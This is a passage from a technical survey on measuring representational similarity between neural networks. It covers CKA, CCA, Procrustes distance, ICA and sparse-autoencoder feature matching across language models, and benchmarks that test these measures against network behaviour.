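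Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same effect in layers before the last one. In the collapsed layers, the main directions of the activations had a linear CKA close to 1 with the targets, and a linear readout predicted the targets about as well as the whole network did. Any two such layers trained on the same targets must also have a high CKA with each other. If each has a CKA of 0.99 with the targets, the triangle inequality for the corresponding angles implies that their CKA with each other is at least 0.96. This score would result from the shared targets and give no information about the earlier steps of the computation.

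### A problem with the shape component

If ICA recovers shared targets, the number of matches should equal the number of targets in common. The experiments gave three, one and three matches, as this explanation predicts, but the numbering of the components fits it less well.

In the first and third experiments, the matches involved components 1, 2 and 3 of the ten-unit network, which Satoh and colleagues associate with size, colour and shape. The match in the second experiment involved component 5 of the same network, which they also associate with shape. The two shape interpretations cannot both be right, because whitening makes a network's components uncorrelated. If one of the first three had a correlation of 0.94 with shape, component 5's correlation with shape could be at most 0.34.

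The conflict would remain even if SOBI left the targets partly mixed, so that none of the first three components was purely shape. Together, those three match the components of the three-unit network, which must contain almost all the variation in the three targets. Component 5 could have a correlation of at most about 0.6 with shape. Unless one of the published component numbers is wrong, the second experiment probably found something other than shape, and the shape information that both networks needed did not produce a match of its own.

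Position is one candidate. The second network had learned to report it, and the first may have retained it without needing it. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, found this kind of retention when they trained networks on dSprites to classify only the type of shape. They then fitted linear readouts for the attributes and measured the correlation between the predicted and true values:

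| Attribute | Raw pixels | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of shape | 0.26 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Vertical position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

These networks represented size and position well, although the training labels included neither. Reizinger and colleagues also proved that a classifier can recover all the underlying factors up to a linear map if the data form clusters of a particular kind and training reaches the lowest possible error. In simulations that met these conditions, a linear readout explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the factors when there were five, but 82.1 per cent when there were 20. Their networks had hundreds of hidden units, so the results may not apply to a layer of ten units.

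If component 5 does carry position, the match is more interesting than one on a shared target, because the first network did not need position to produce its outputs. The position information could still come straight from the images, since a linear readout predicts position from the raw pixels with a correlation of 0.92. Correlating the component with each attribute would show whether it tracks position, shape or some combination.

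### Controls that would test the interpretation

The same correlations with size, shape, colour and position would test whether shared targets also explain the other matches. If the components in the first and third experiments were almost identical to the targets, their agreement would show little more than that both networks had learned the task. Removing one component from the hidden activations and measuring which output changed would show whether the network uses that component, which a correlation cannot establish.

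The choice of networks also limits the evidence. The comparisons involve only four networks, each the most accurate of five, and every comparison includes the ten-unit network. Selecting for low error favours networks whose activations contain the targets almost perfectly. The first dataset alone produced 50 trained sigmoid networks, which form 1,225 pairs. Comparing all of them would show how often matches occur and whether less accurate networks have fewer. If equally accurate networks sometimes failed to match, the method would be detecting a difference that was not apparent from their outputs.

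The matches are unlikely to be due to chance. If two components had unrelated values on 200 images, their correlation would typically have a magnitude of about 0.07, and the strongest correlation among 100 such pairs would be only about 0.2. Hyvärinen describes a stricter null baseline, which keeps the whitened activations but replaces ICA's rotation with a random one. For a signal contained in the ten-unit network's activations, the closest of ten randomly rotated components would have an average correlation of about 0.6, or a distance between 12 and 13. The matches are much closer than that, so they appear to reflect a similar choice of axes as well as a shared subspace.

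Neither baseline shows that training produced the agreement. Size and colour both affect the total brightness of an image, so even units with random weights will respond to them. Applying the method to untrained networks, and to the pixels directly, would show how much of the agreement comes from the images. Reizinger and colleagues used both controls when they looked for attributes of photographs in trained classifiers. They could also read some attributes, such as whether an image was darker or brighter than usual, from untrained networks or from the pixels.

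The order of the images needs a separate test because SOBI depends on it. A list of combinations often runs through all the values of one attribute before changing the next, so some attributes change quickly and others slowly. This would create the timing differences SOBI needs, even though the order is irrelevant to networks that process each image separately. The researchers could shuffle the images, using the same new order for both networks, and run SOBI again. If the matches disappeared, the separation would have depended on the order of the images in the video. They could also run FastICA, which ignores the order.

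Shuffling the inputs is informative only if at least one network has more dimensions than the shared information requires. When two layers span exactly the same subspace, SOBI gives them the same components whatever the order of the inputs, even if those components are arbitrary mixtures. Two accurate three-unit networks trained on size, shape and colour would therefore still match after shuffling.

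CCA would show what ICA adds to a comparison of subspaces. In the first experiment, accurate outputs guarantee three high canonical correlations, and ICA could add only the identification of individual signals. The second experiment would be more revealing, because if the second network also output shape accurately, this would guarantee only one high correlation, for shape. A second high correlation would suggest that the networks share information their common target did not require.

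Linear CKA would add information about scale. Whitening gives every component the same variance, so a matched component may account for much of the activity in one layer and very little in the other. A low CKA alongside three matched components would suggest that most of the variation in at least one layer lay outside those components, or that the shared signals had very different strengths in the two networks.

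## Finding shared components in larger models, 2023 to 2026

Satoh and colleagues compared layers of at most ten hidden units in networks that had learned a few chosen attributes of simple shapes. In the same year, *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or images. These embeddings had hundreds of dimensions and came from models trained on ordinary text and photographs.

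### Matching components across languages

Their main test used fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers. They took 50,000 words in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese), with embeddings that had been learned from each language separately. They then matched the components in four steps:

1. Run FastICA on each language by itself, and flip signs so that each component's longer tail is positive.
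2. Take word pairs from a bilingual dictionary, such as 11,965 pairs for English and Spanish. Each pair serves as one probe input.
3. Correlate all 300 English components with all 300 components of the other language.
4. Pair the two components with the highest correlation, set them aside, and repeat with the rest.

Unlike the greedy matching that Li and colleagues used for hidden units, this procedure never gives two components the same partner.

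Many of the matched components had recognisable topics, including first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. Among the 100 best-matched components in English and Spanish, correlations were clearly positive within matched pairs and mostly close to zero between unmatched components. Principal components gave weaker correlations within matched pairs and more stray correlations between unmatched components. Both methods start from the same whitened data and differ only by a rotation. But principal components depend on variance alone, so two directions with nearly equal variance can mix differently in each language.

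Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the matched components to translate English words into five languages. The table gives the percentage of words whose top-ranked candidate was a correct translation, for two collections of fastText embeddings. For the "distorted" columns, they first applied a different random linear map to each language's embeddings.

| Method | First collection | First, distorted | Second collection | Second, distorted |
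|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear map | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Fitted rotation | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Principal components | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

ICA did far better than principal components, and the distortion hardly affected it because whitening removes linear distortions. On the undistorted embeddings, however, the fitted maps did much better than ICA, so the matched components capture only part of what the languages have in common. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that ICA scored higher on the second collection because its creators had already aligned the languages, but that seems unlikely because the random maps should have undone the alignment and the score stayed at 43.3.

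The same procedure matched fastText with BERT, a language model whose embedding of a word depends on the sentence. BERT's component for ships and the sea was strong for "shore" when the word meant a coast but almost zero in the phrase "shore up", so it depended on the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

The researchers also ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through five image models and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. Components again matched well between models, and some also matched fastText components when the researchers linked photographs to words through the category names. The reference model came from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, so its agreement with word embeddings is not very surprising. The other four were standard ImageNet classifiers, so their shared labels could explain some of the agreement, as shared targets could in the experiments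 by Satoh and colleagues.

### Making ICA work on language models

Language-model activations caused two problems for standard FastICA, according to *ICA Lens*, a study from June 2026. A few tokens produce far larger activations than the rest, which distorts the whitening. FastICA also normally continues until every component has stopped changing, so a handful that keep oscillating can make it reject a layer with hundreds of stable ones. The researchers made three changes:

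- they divided each activation pattern by its length before centring and whitening;
- they accepted a layer once 95 per cent of its components had settled, and flagged the others as unstable;
- if a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

Standard FastICA succeeded on 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small when given a million activation patterns. Dividing each pattern by its length raised this to 8, and the 95 per cent rule raised it to 10. The division discards how strongly each input drives the layer, so any comparison based on these components would ignore differences in that strength.

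The researchers fitted every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, then drew 50 components at random from each model. Annotators could label 142 of the 150, and had high confidence in 127 of the labels. A second annotator wrote new test sentences for those 127 and found full support for 121 and partial support for six. This test was not blind, because the second annotator knew the original labels. One GPT-2 component responded to the word "after". Replacing "after" with "when" in a test sentence cut the size of the response from 22.4 to 1.0. Other components responded to discussions of video games or to repeated section headings.

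*ICA Lens* fits each model separately and does not match components between models, so its results alone do not show that the models are similar. Components labelled "financial" in two models could respond to different sentences. Yamagiwa and colleagues' matching procedure could test whether they do.

### Dictionaries with more directions than units

ICA can find at most as many components as a layer has units. If networks represent more features than that, as *Toy Models of Superposition* proposes, ICA must miss or merge some of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit. It is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. A common version computes

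z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)), then x̂ = W₂z + b.

x is the activation pattern, and z lists the strengths of the dictionary's features. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and b and c are learned constants. Training makes the rebuilt pattern x̂ as close to x as possible.

Network A's two-unit layer could have a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation pattern (1, 1) is then 1.41 times the third direction, so one feature is enough to rebuild it. ICA gives only two components for this layer, and rebuilding the same pattern takes both.

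To test whether the two methods find the same directions, *ICA Lens* compared each ICA component with the closest direction in a public SAE, as measured by cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Among the 50 components sampled from each model, the median cosine was between 0.42 and 0.44, and individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the closest of 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the lowest values indicate no match. In the examples with the lowest cosines, the closest SAE feature was also inactive on the token that most activated the ICA component. The two methods therefore overlap, but each finds directions that the other lacks.

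### Matching separate dictionaries or training one

Researchers can look for SAE features that several models share by training a dictionary for each model and matching the features afterwards, or by training one dictionary for all the models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) compared both approaches on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers recorded activations only at points where all four had read exactly the same text. They collected 4 million such points. Each model has its own encoder (W₁ above) and decoder (W₂), but feature 500, for example, is supposed to be the same feature in every model. Training works as follows:

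1. Each encoder turns its model's activations into strengths for 32,768 features.
2. In half of the training steps, the models choose 128 features together. The program scales each model's list of strengths to the same length, adds the lists and keeps the highest totals. In the other half, one randomly chosen model picks the features for all four.
3. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activations from that model's feature strengths, and then does so again from the strengths in each of the other models.

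After training, each model can choose its features alone. Used this way, the shared dictionary explained nearly as much of the variance in new activations as separate SAEs did:

| Model | Separate SAE | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.838 | 0.804 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.807 | 0.794 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.812 | 0.795 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.868 | 0.821 |
| Mean | 0.831 | 0.803 |

For the same piece of text, the four models independently chose an average of 59 of the 128 features in common. Ognev and colleagues then correlated each feature's strength in one model with its strength in another. For the separate SAEs, they gave each feature its best-correlated partner and let several features share one. The medians were:

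| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden units, best match in another model | 0.14 |
| Separate SAEs, different models | 0.43 |
| Separate SAEs, same model, different random starts | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, different models | 0.79 |

In the third row, two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 activations matched at only 0.77. Comparing separately trained dictionaries therefore understates how similar two models are, because the dictionaries vary even for the same model. But SharedSAE scored slightly higher than this on different models, so its score must partly reflect the joint training. The 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs, so its exact value is uncertain.

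### A shared space for several tools

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, published in August, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) gave models a shared space before training any dictionary. Each model has a linear map into a 3,072-dimensional space and another map back out, and all the models share two small networks that process the values in between. Training rewards rebuilding a model's own activations, rebuilding another model's activations for the same text, and placing different models' activations for the same text closer together than activations for different texts.

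The researchers trained this interface on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They then froze it and added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only that model's two maps. Activations mapped into the shared space and back explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in the first four models' normalised activations, but only 73 per cent in OLMo's, probably because its layer has 4,096 units and the shared space has only 3,072 dimensions.

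Kim and colleagues next trained one SAE in the shared space, using only the first four models. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. For each pair of models given the same text, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. This overlap was 0.59 to 0.61 for pairs of the first four models and 0.60 to 0.61 for pairs that included OLMo. An overlap of 0.6 means that about 24 of the 32 features active in one model were also active in the other.

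They estimated the chance level at about 0.001, which is too low if some features are active much more often than others. Ognev and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling only features that were used about equally often. About 3 of 128 choices then agreed by chance, compared with 0.5 if all features had been equally common. The observed overlaps are far above both baselines.

To choose the five models, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama and each of nine candidates, then checked how often the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. They kept Llama and the four candidates that succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time and were left out. The high overlaps therefore apply to models already known to be compatible.

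The rejected models may not represent text differently. Ognev and colleagues successfully included a smaller Gemma 3 model after they chose layers without extreme activations and corrected for large differences in scale. The screen may have failed for technical reasons, like some of the linear predictions that Li and colleagues tried in deeper layers.

### Agreement that joint training can impose

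Training for both shared systems rewards representing the same text in the same way across models, so the training itself might produce high agreement. Results from SPARC, an earlier shared-dictionary method, show that this can happen. SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 when Ognev and colleagues selected features jointly for the four models, but zero when they selected them separately for each model. Even then, about 7,600 frequently used features agreed across models, but the much larger number of rare ones did not.

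Joint training cannot easily make two models' features agree on new text unless both layers contain related information, because each encoder is only a linear map followed by a cutoff. But many different dictionaries can describe the same activations almost equally well, and joint training selects one on which the models agree. CCA similarly chooses directions in one layer that correlate with directions in the other. A shared feature therefore shows that both models contain a signal, but separate analyses of the models might not have found it.

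Ognev and colleagues tested the objection in several ways:

- **Independent choice.** SharedSAE's median correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.79 when each model chose its features alone.
- **Less pressure to agree.** In an earlier version, they stopped rewarding the models for rebuilding one another's activations, and the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. That reward had therefore produced some of the agreement. The models still chose features together in training, so the remaining 0.70 is not free of pressure either.
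- **Different text.** On Wikipedia, which the dictionary had not been trained on, the correlation was 0.72.
- **A model added later.** They trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Over the four possible choices, the correlation was again 0.79, and reconstruction was 98 per cent as good as with the added model's own SAE.

The last test shows that a dictionary can describe a model whose activations were not used to train it. However, the new model's encoder is still trained to reproduce features learned from the other models. A stricter test trained only a decoder, which had to reconstruct the new model's activations from another model's features. The decoder explained 80 per cent as much variance as the model's own SAE for Gemma, and 88 per cent as much for Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model with a partly different design. Because this test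 trained no encoder for the new model, its results are the best evidence that the models share much of the information in the features.

The features' directions agreed less than their strengths did. Ognev and colleagues used RSA to compare the geometry of the decoder directions and got a score of 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled features. Two models can therefore respond to the same texts with features arranged quite differently in their activation spaces.

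The interface by Kim and colleagues has fewer safeguards. Its training directly pulls the representations of matching texts together before the SAE is trained, so some overlap between features is almost guaranteed. Adding OLMo later does not remove the problem, because its encoder is trained to match the average of the other models. The five rejected candidates show that fitting a linear map does not make every pair of models match, which is some reassurance. Training the full interface on those candidates, or on untrained networks, would be a stronger test.

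Shared dictionaries are also poorly suited to finding features unique to one model. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 features, or 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, that responded in a single model. But a feature that matters to only one model is less likely to be selected when selection depends on all four models together, and it does not help reconstruct the activations of the other three. Unique features may instead be part of the variance that the shared dictionary fails to explain.

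A feature that responds to the same text in two models may affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues added the same feature to each model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This understates the agreement in meaning, because one model sometimes promoted an English word and another its Chinese equivalent. Features for broad topics, such as geology, often steered all four models towards that topic, but features that detected particular words, such as month names, never steered any of them.

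## Testing the measures against known differences, 2021 to 2026

If CKA gives 0.8 and PWCCA gives 0.5 for the same pair of layers, there is no true similarity score to check them against. Researchers therefore test the measures on cases where they have other grounds for expecting a particular result. Kornblith and colleagues, for example, assumed that corresponding layers of identically designed networks should match. From 2021, several groups based their tests on what the networks could do.

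In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) borrowed two requirements from statistics. A measure should respond to changes that affect function (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues began with the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 768 units. To check specificity, they took five pairs of models trained from different random starting weights and measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so changing the random start had more effect than a large change in depth. CKA did much better. By that measure, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance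 did better than PWCCA but worse than CKA, and could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

To test the measures' sensitivity, the researchers deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with those that had the least variance. They then trained a linear readout on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A measure counted as detecting the deletion once its distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded its usual distance between models with different starting weights. With the last layer intact, the readout was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

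| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Readout accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Network C shows why CKA responds so late. On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its first hidden unit has 100 times the variance of its second. Setting the second unit to zero changes the outputs from 0, 2, 3 and 5 to 0, 2, 0 and 2, yet linear CKA between the old and new layers is 0.99995. The Procrustes similarity is also high, at 0.995, but it is about 100 times as far below 1. CCA falls to 0.5 if the missing direction counts as a correlation of zero, but because it weights all directions equally, it also responds to low-variance directions that differ between random starts for no important reason.

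These two cases rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also devised a numerical test:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or starting weights.
2. Measure a behaviour for each one, such as the accuracy of a linear readout.
3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
4. Rank the others by their distance from the reference, and again by how far their accuracy falls below it.
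5. Compute the correlation between the two rankings.

Some tests used accuracy on inputs unlike the training data instead of a readout. For example, HANS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where one does not follow from the other, such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge". The table gives Spearman correlations for BERT models and for 14-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10.

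| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and starting weights | Readout, matching answers to questions | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: layer and starting weights | Readout, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: deleted components and starting weights | Readout, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: final training on the task | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
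| BERT: all training | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: all training | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Residual: layer and starting weights | Readout, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Residual: layer and starting weights | Readout, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Residual: starting weights | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

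The image networks have no PWCCA scores because their layers had more units than there were inputs. Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure and never came last in the six language tests, but its lead was small. Its average over those tests was 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA.

The HANS result complicates the idea of specificity. The 100 models tested started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random choices made during their final training. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The measures detected some of this variation using only activations on ordinary sentences. A measure insensitive to all differences caused by random choices in training would have missed it.

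None of the measures did well when the entire training process varied. Two networks could then differ in how well they handled antonyms, numbers or blurred photographs without any clear sign of it in the similarity scores. Ding and colleagues offered these cases as a challenge for later measures.

A linear readout also has a weakness as a standard, because it can show that a layer contains information the network may not use. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (2024) instead removed groups of units from image classifiers and recorded how the networks' performance changed. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Procrustes distance and CKA agreed with these changes better than CCA-based measures did.

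### Changing CKA without changing accuracy

The deletion tests showed that CKA can stay high while a layer loses information. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that CKA can also fall sharply even though the network works as well as before.

Adding one hidden unit to Network A illustrates this. The unit computes max(0, 1000(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) and has an outgoing weight of zero, so it never affects the output. It produces 1,000 for the input (1, 1) and zero for the other three. Linear CKA between the original layer and the enlarged one is only 0.47, because the new unit accounts for nearly all the variance in the enlarged layer. CKA in effect compares the original layer with the new unit alone, which has the same activation for three of the four inputs.

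Davari and colleagues proved a general result. Divide the probe inputs into two groups and move one group's activations away from the other's in a straight line, without changing the arrangement inside either group. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and altered layers approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/L × √D.

Here ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is that group's mean activation pattern in the original centred layer, and L is the average squared length of all the patterns. The quantity D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components, estimates how many directions the layer effectively uses. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D is 10.

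The smaller group can be a single input. With 10,000 inputs, one outlier of average length, and a D of 100, the limit is about 1/9,999 × 1 × 10, or 0.001. The other 9,999 inputs keep exactly the same arrangement.

Such a shift does not affect the next layer if that layer's weights give no importance to the direction the points moved in. A shift can also leave classification intact by moving a whole category further from the boundary separating it from the others. Davari and colleagues tested this using the activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier's last hidden layer for 10,000 training images. CKA fell to nearly zero as they moved a category away, although the same linear classifier remained more than 90 per cent accurate on both the original and shifted activations. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much further.

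The RBF kernel gave only partial protection. In a test with two clusters of artificial points, moving one cluster lowered CKA to below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with wider RBF kernels. CKA was unaffected with an RBF bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, but that bandwidth had done worse than wider ones in the layer-matching test.

The most striking experiment trained a network to produce chosen CKA scores. Davari and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 85.9 per cent accurate. They continued training it with two goals, to keep its original outputs and to make the CKA between its layers match a target. The results were:

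| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the heatmap of scores between layers look like a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy above 85 per cent. In wide residual networks, they removed the blocks of similar layers that Nguyen and colleagues had studied, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In the network with high CKA between all layers, they found that training had moved some images from a single category far away from everything else. The training objective did not specify this shift, but it is the kind the theorem describes.

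Equal accuracy doesn't prove that every output stayed the same, although the training also rewarded unchanged outputs. These networks are also artificial, since ordinary training does not aim at a CKA score. Davari and colleagues accept that such shifts may never occur in many applications, and they did not want to discredit CKA in general. But a few plain-coloured images dominated CKA in Nguyen and colleagues' wide networks, so ordinary training can produce something similar. The danger is greatest when researchers download a network without knowing how it was trained.

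Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance, but this gives little extra protection against a distant outlier. The Procrustes similarity between network A and its enlarged version is 0.58, and it would fall to about 0.01 in the example with 10,000 inputs. Their CCA similarity is still 1 because the enlarged version contains both original units. The researchers also suggest plotting the activations, which would reveal an outlier immediately.

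### The ReSi benchmark

These studies compared only a few measures, and each used its own standard. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets. The networks classified images, text or the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The benchmark has six tests:

- **Accuracy difference.** Networks with more similar representations should have more similar accuracy.
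- **Output difference.** They should also give more similar answers to individual inputs.
- **Label randomisation.** Networks trained with the same share of random labels should be more similar to one another than to networks trained with a different share.
- **Shortcuts.** The same should hold for networks whose training data contained an artificial clue to the label, grouped by how reliable the clue was.
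- **Augmentation.** It should hold again for networks grouped by how heavily the researchers had altered the training inputs, a common way to make networks more robust.
- **Layer order.** Within one network, layers should become less similar as the distance between them increases.

The first two tests use the networks' predictions as the standard, while the other four rely on how the researchers built the groups or chose the layers. All but the layer-order test use the last hidden layer.

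No measure was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first for language but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two networks, was best for images. Measures based on neighbours also did best on graphs. Procrustes distance was in the top half in all three domains, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

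The rankings hide large differences between tests. The results below are for BERT models trained to classify film reviews. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other rows show how well the scores distinguished pairs in the same group from pairs in different groups, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
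| Output difference | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Label randomisation | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Layer order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

All four measures put the layers in nearly the right order, but this result did little to predict how they performed on the other tests. Results did not carry over between domains either. On an 18-layer residual network for images, all four scored at least 0.99 in the shortcut test, but PWCCA scored 0.11 for layer order.

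Small choices in preparing the activations also affected the scores. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one of which first scales both activation matrices to the same overall size. With BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 in the label-randomisation test and the unscaled version scored 0.86. The size of the activations apparently helped distinguish networks that had memorised random labels.

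Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks in each group behaved as intended, but they could not fully control what the networks learned. Two networks trained on the same shortcut might still process it differently, and a measure that correctly detected this difference could score lower as a result. The two prediction tests have a different weakness because their networks vary only in their random seeds, which often makes the differences in accuracy small and hard to predict.

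Researchers have since used the benchmark to test new measures. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) used it to test versions of CKA that combine several layers. Their method converts each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities for stepping from one input to another. It then multiplies the tables for successive layers, so two inputs get a high probability if some third input is close to the first in one layer and to the second in the next. The method compares these products, which describe relationships that persist through the network, instead of single layers. It achieved the best results so far in several of the accuracy and output tests for language and images.

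### Comparing measures with behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), Bo, Soni and colleagues used more varied networks and recorded their behaviour in more detail. Their 19 vision models included convolutional networks, transformers and untrained versions of four designs. For each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear readout on every model's activations, mostly from the last layer before the output. They then compared the readouts' predictions on new images, for example by checking whether two models confused the same categories or failed on the same images.

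This produced two tables for each dataset, one with the representational similarity of every pair of models and one with their behavioural similarity. The average correlations between the two tables were:

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, a common measure in neuroscience, is how accurately a linear regression predicts one system's activations from the other's. It did poorly because the regression is flexible enough to predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's.

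Different ways of measuring behaviour mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.58 among the representational measures. Bo and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated groups of models, dividing the difference between the groups' average scores by the spread within them. Procrustes distance scored 3.73 at separating trained from untrained models, but CCA scored only 0.57 and linear predictivity 0.55. Soft matching was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, at 1.61. The behavioural measures hardly separated those two designs, scoring at most 0.61.

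The contrast between trained and untrained models may explain much of the ranking. An untrained network makes very different mistakes from a trained one, so any measure that separates them will correlate with behaviour. The measures that separated them best also agreed most with behaviour. The high correlation for Procrustes distance therefore doesn't show that it can predict which of two good classifiers makes mistakes more like those of a third. Ding and colleagues' weak results on networks that differed only in their training runs suggest that this is much harder. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such fine differences.

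They also point out that a different readout could change the ranking. If later processing used only a few units, measures that match individual units might predict behaviour better. A perfect correlation would not be the right goal either, because two networks can give the same answers through different internal steps.

### Vowels as an outside standard

All these tests compare measures without examining the choice of probe inputs. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026), Khaous and Wisniewski asked how much the inputs affect the result. They chose vowels as their subject because the correct arrangement of vowels is known independently of any network.

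A vowel's sound depends largely on two resonances of the vocal tract, called the first and second formants. The first follows the height of the tongue and the second how far back it is. Phoneticians have used these two numbers since the 1950s to place vowels on a plane, where distances show how far apart the vowels are acoustically. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the formants in recordings of 15 languages and compared the resulting arrangement with 27 representations of the same recordings:

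1. Find every vowel in the recordings and label it.
2. Measure its formants, and take the median for each vowel category as that category's position on the plane.
3. Average a model's activations over the duration of each vowel, and then over all the examples in the category.
4. Use RSA to compare the distances between categories in the model with those on the plane.

The score measures agreement with one property of speech, and a good speech model also has to represent many others. But the formants come from ordinary signal processing, so the standard does not favour any of the models.

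Pretrained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.900. Among the controls, the formant plane compared with itself scored almost exactly 1, spectral features had a median of 0.854, speech networks with random weights scored 0.502, and an image model given pictures of the sound scored 0.330. Standard formulas compute spectral features from the sound without any learning, so a score of 0.85 does not require learning.

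Pretrained models outperformed spectral features by only 0.047, or 9.4 per cent of the range from untrained networks to a perfect match. The advantage was similarly small with linear CKA (8.7 per cent of the corresponding range) and Procrustes distance (6.7 per cent).

### How the choice of vowels changed the result

The choice of vowels mattered much more than the number of vowels. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random sets at each of several sizes from the 28 English vowel categories in the recordings. For each set, they computed the gap between HuBERT-large, a pretrained speech model, and a standard set of spectral features. The average gap stayed between 0.054 and 0.059 across set sizes. But the gaps for two random sets of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the effect of 0.0545 they were meant to measure.

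The spectral features must have been ahead on some of those sets. If every gap had been positive, with an average of about 0.055, the average difference between two gaps could have been at most about 0.11.

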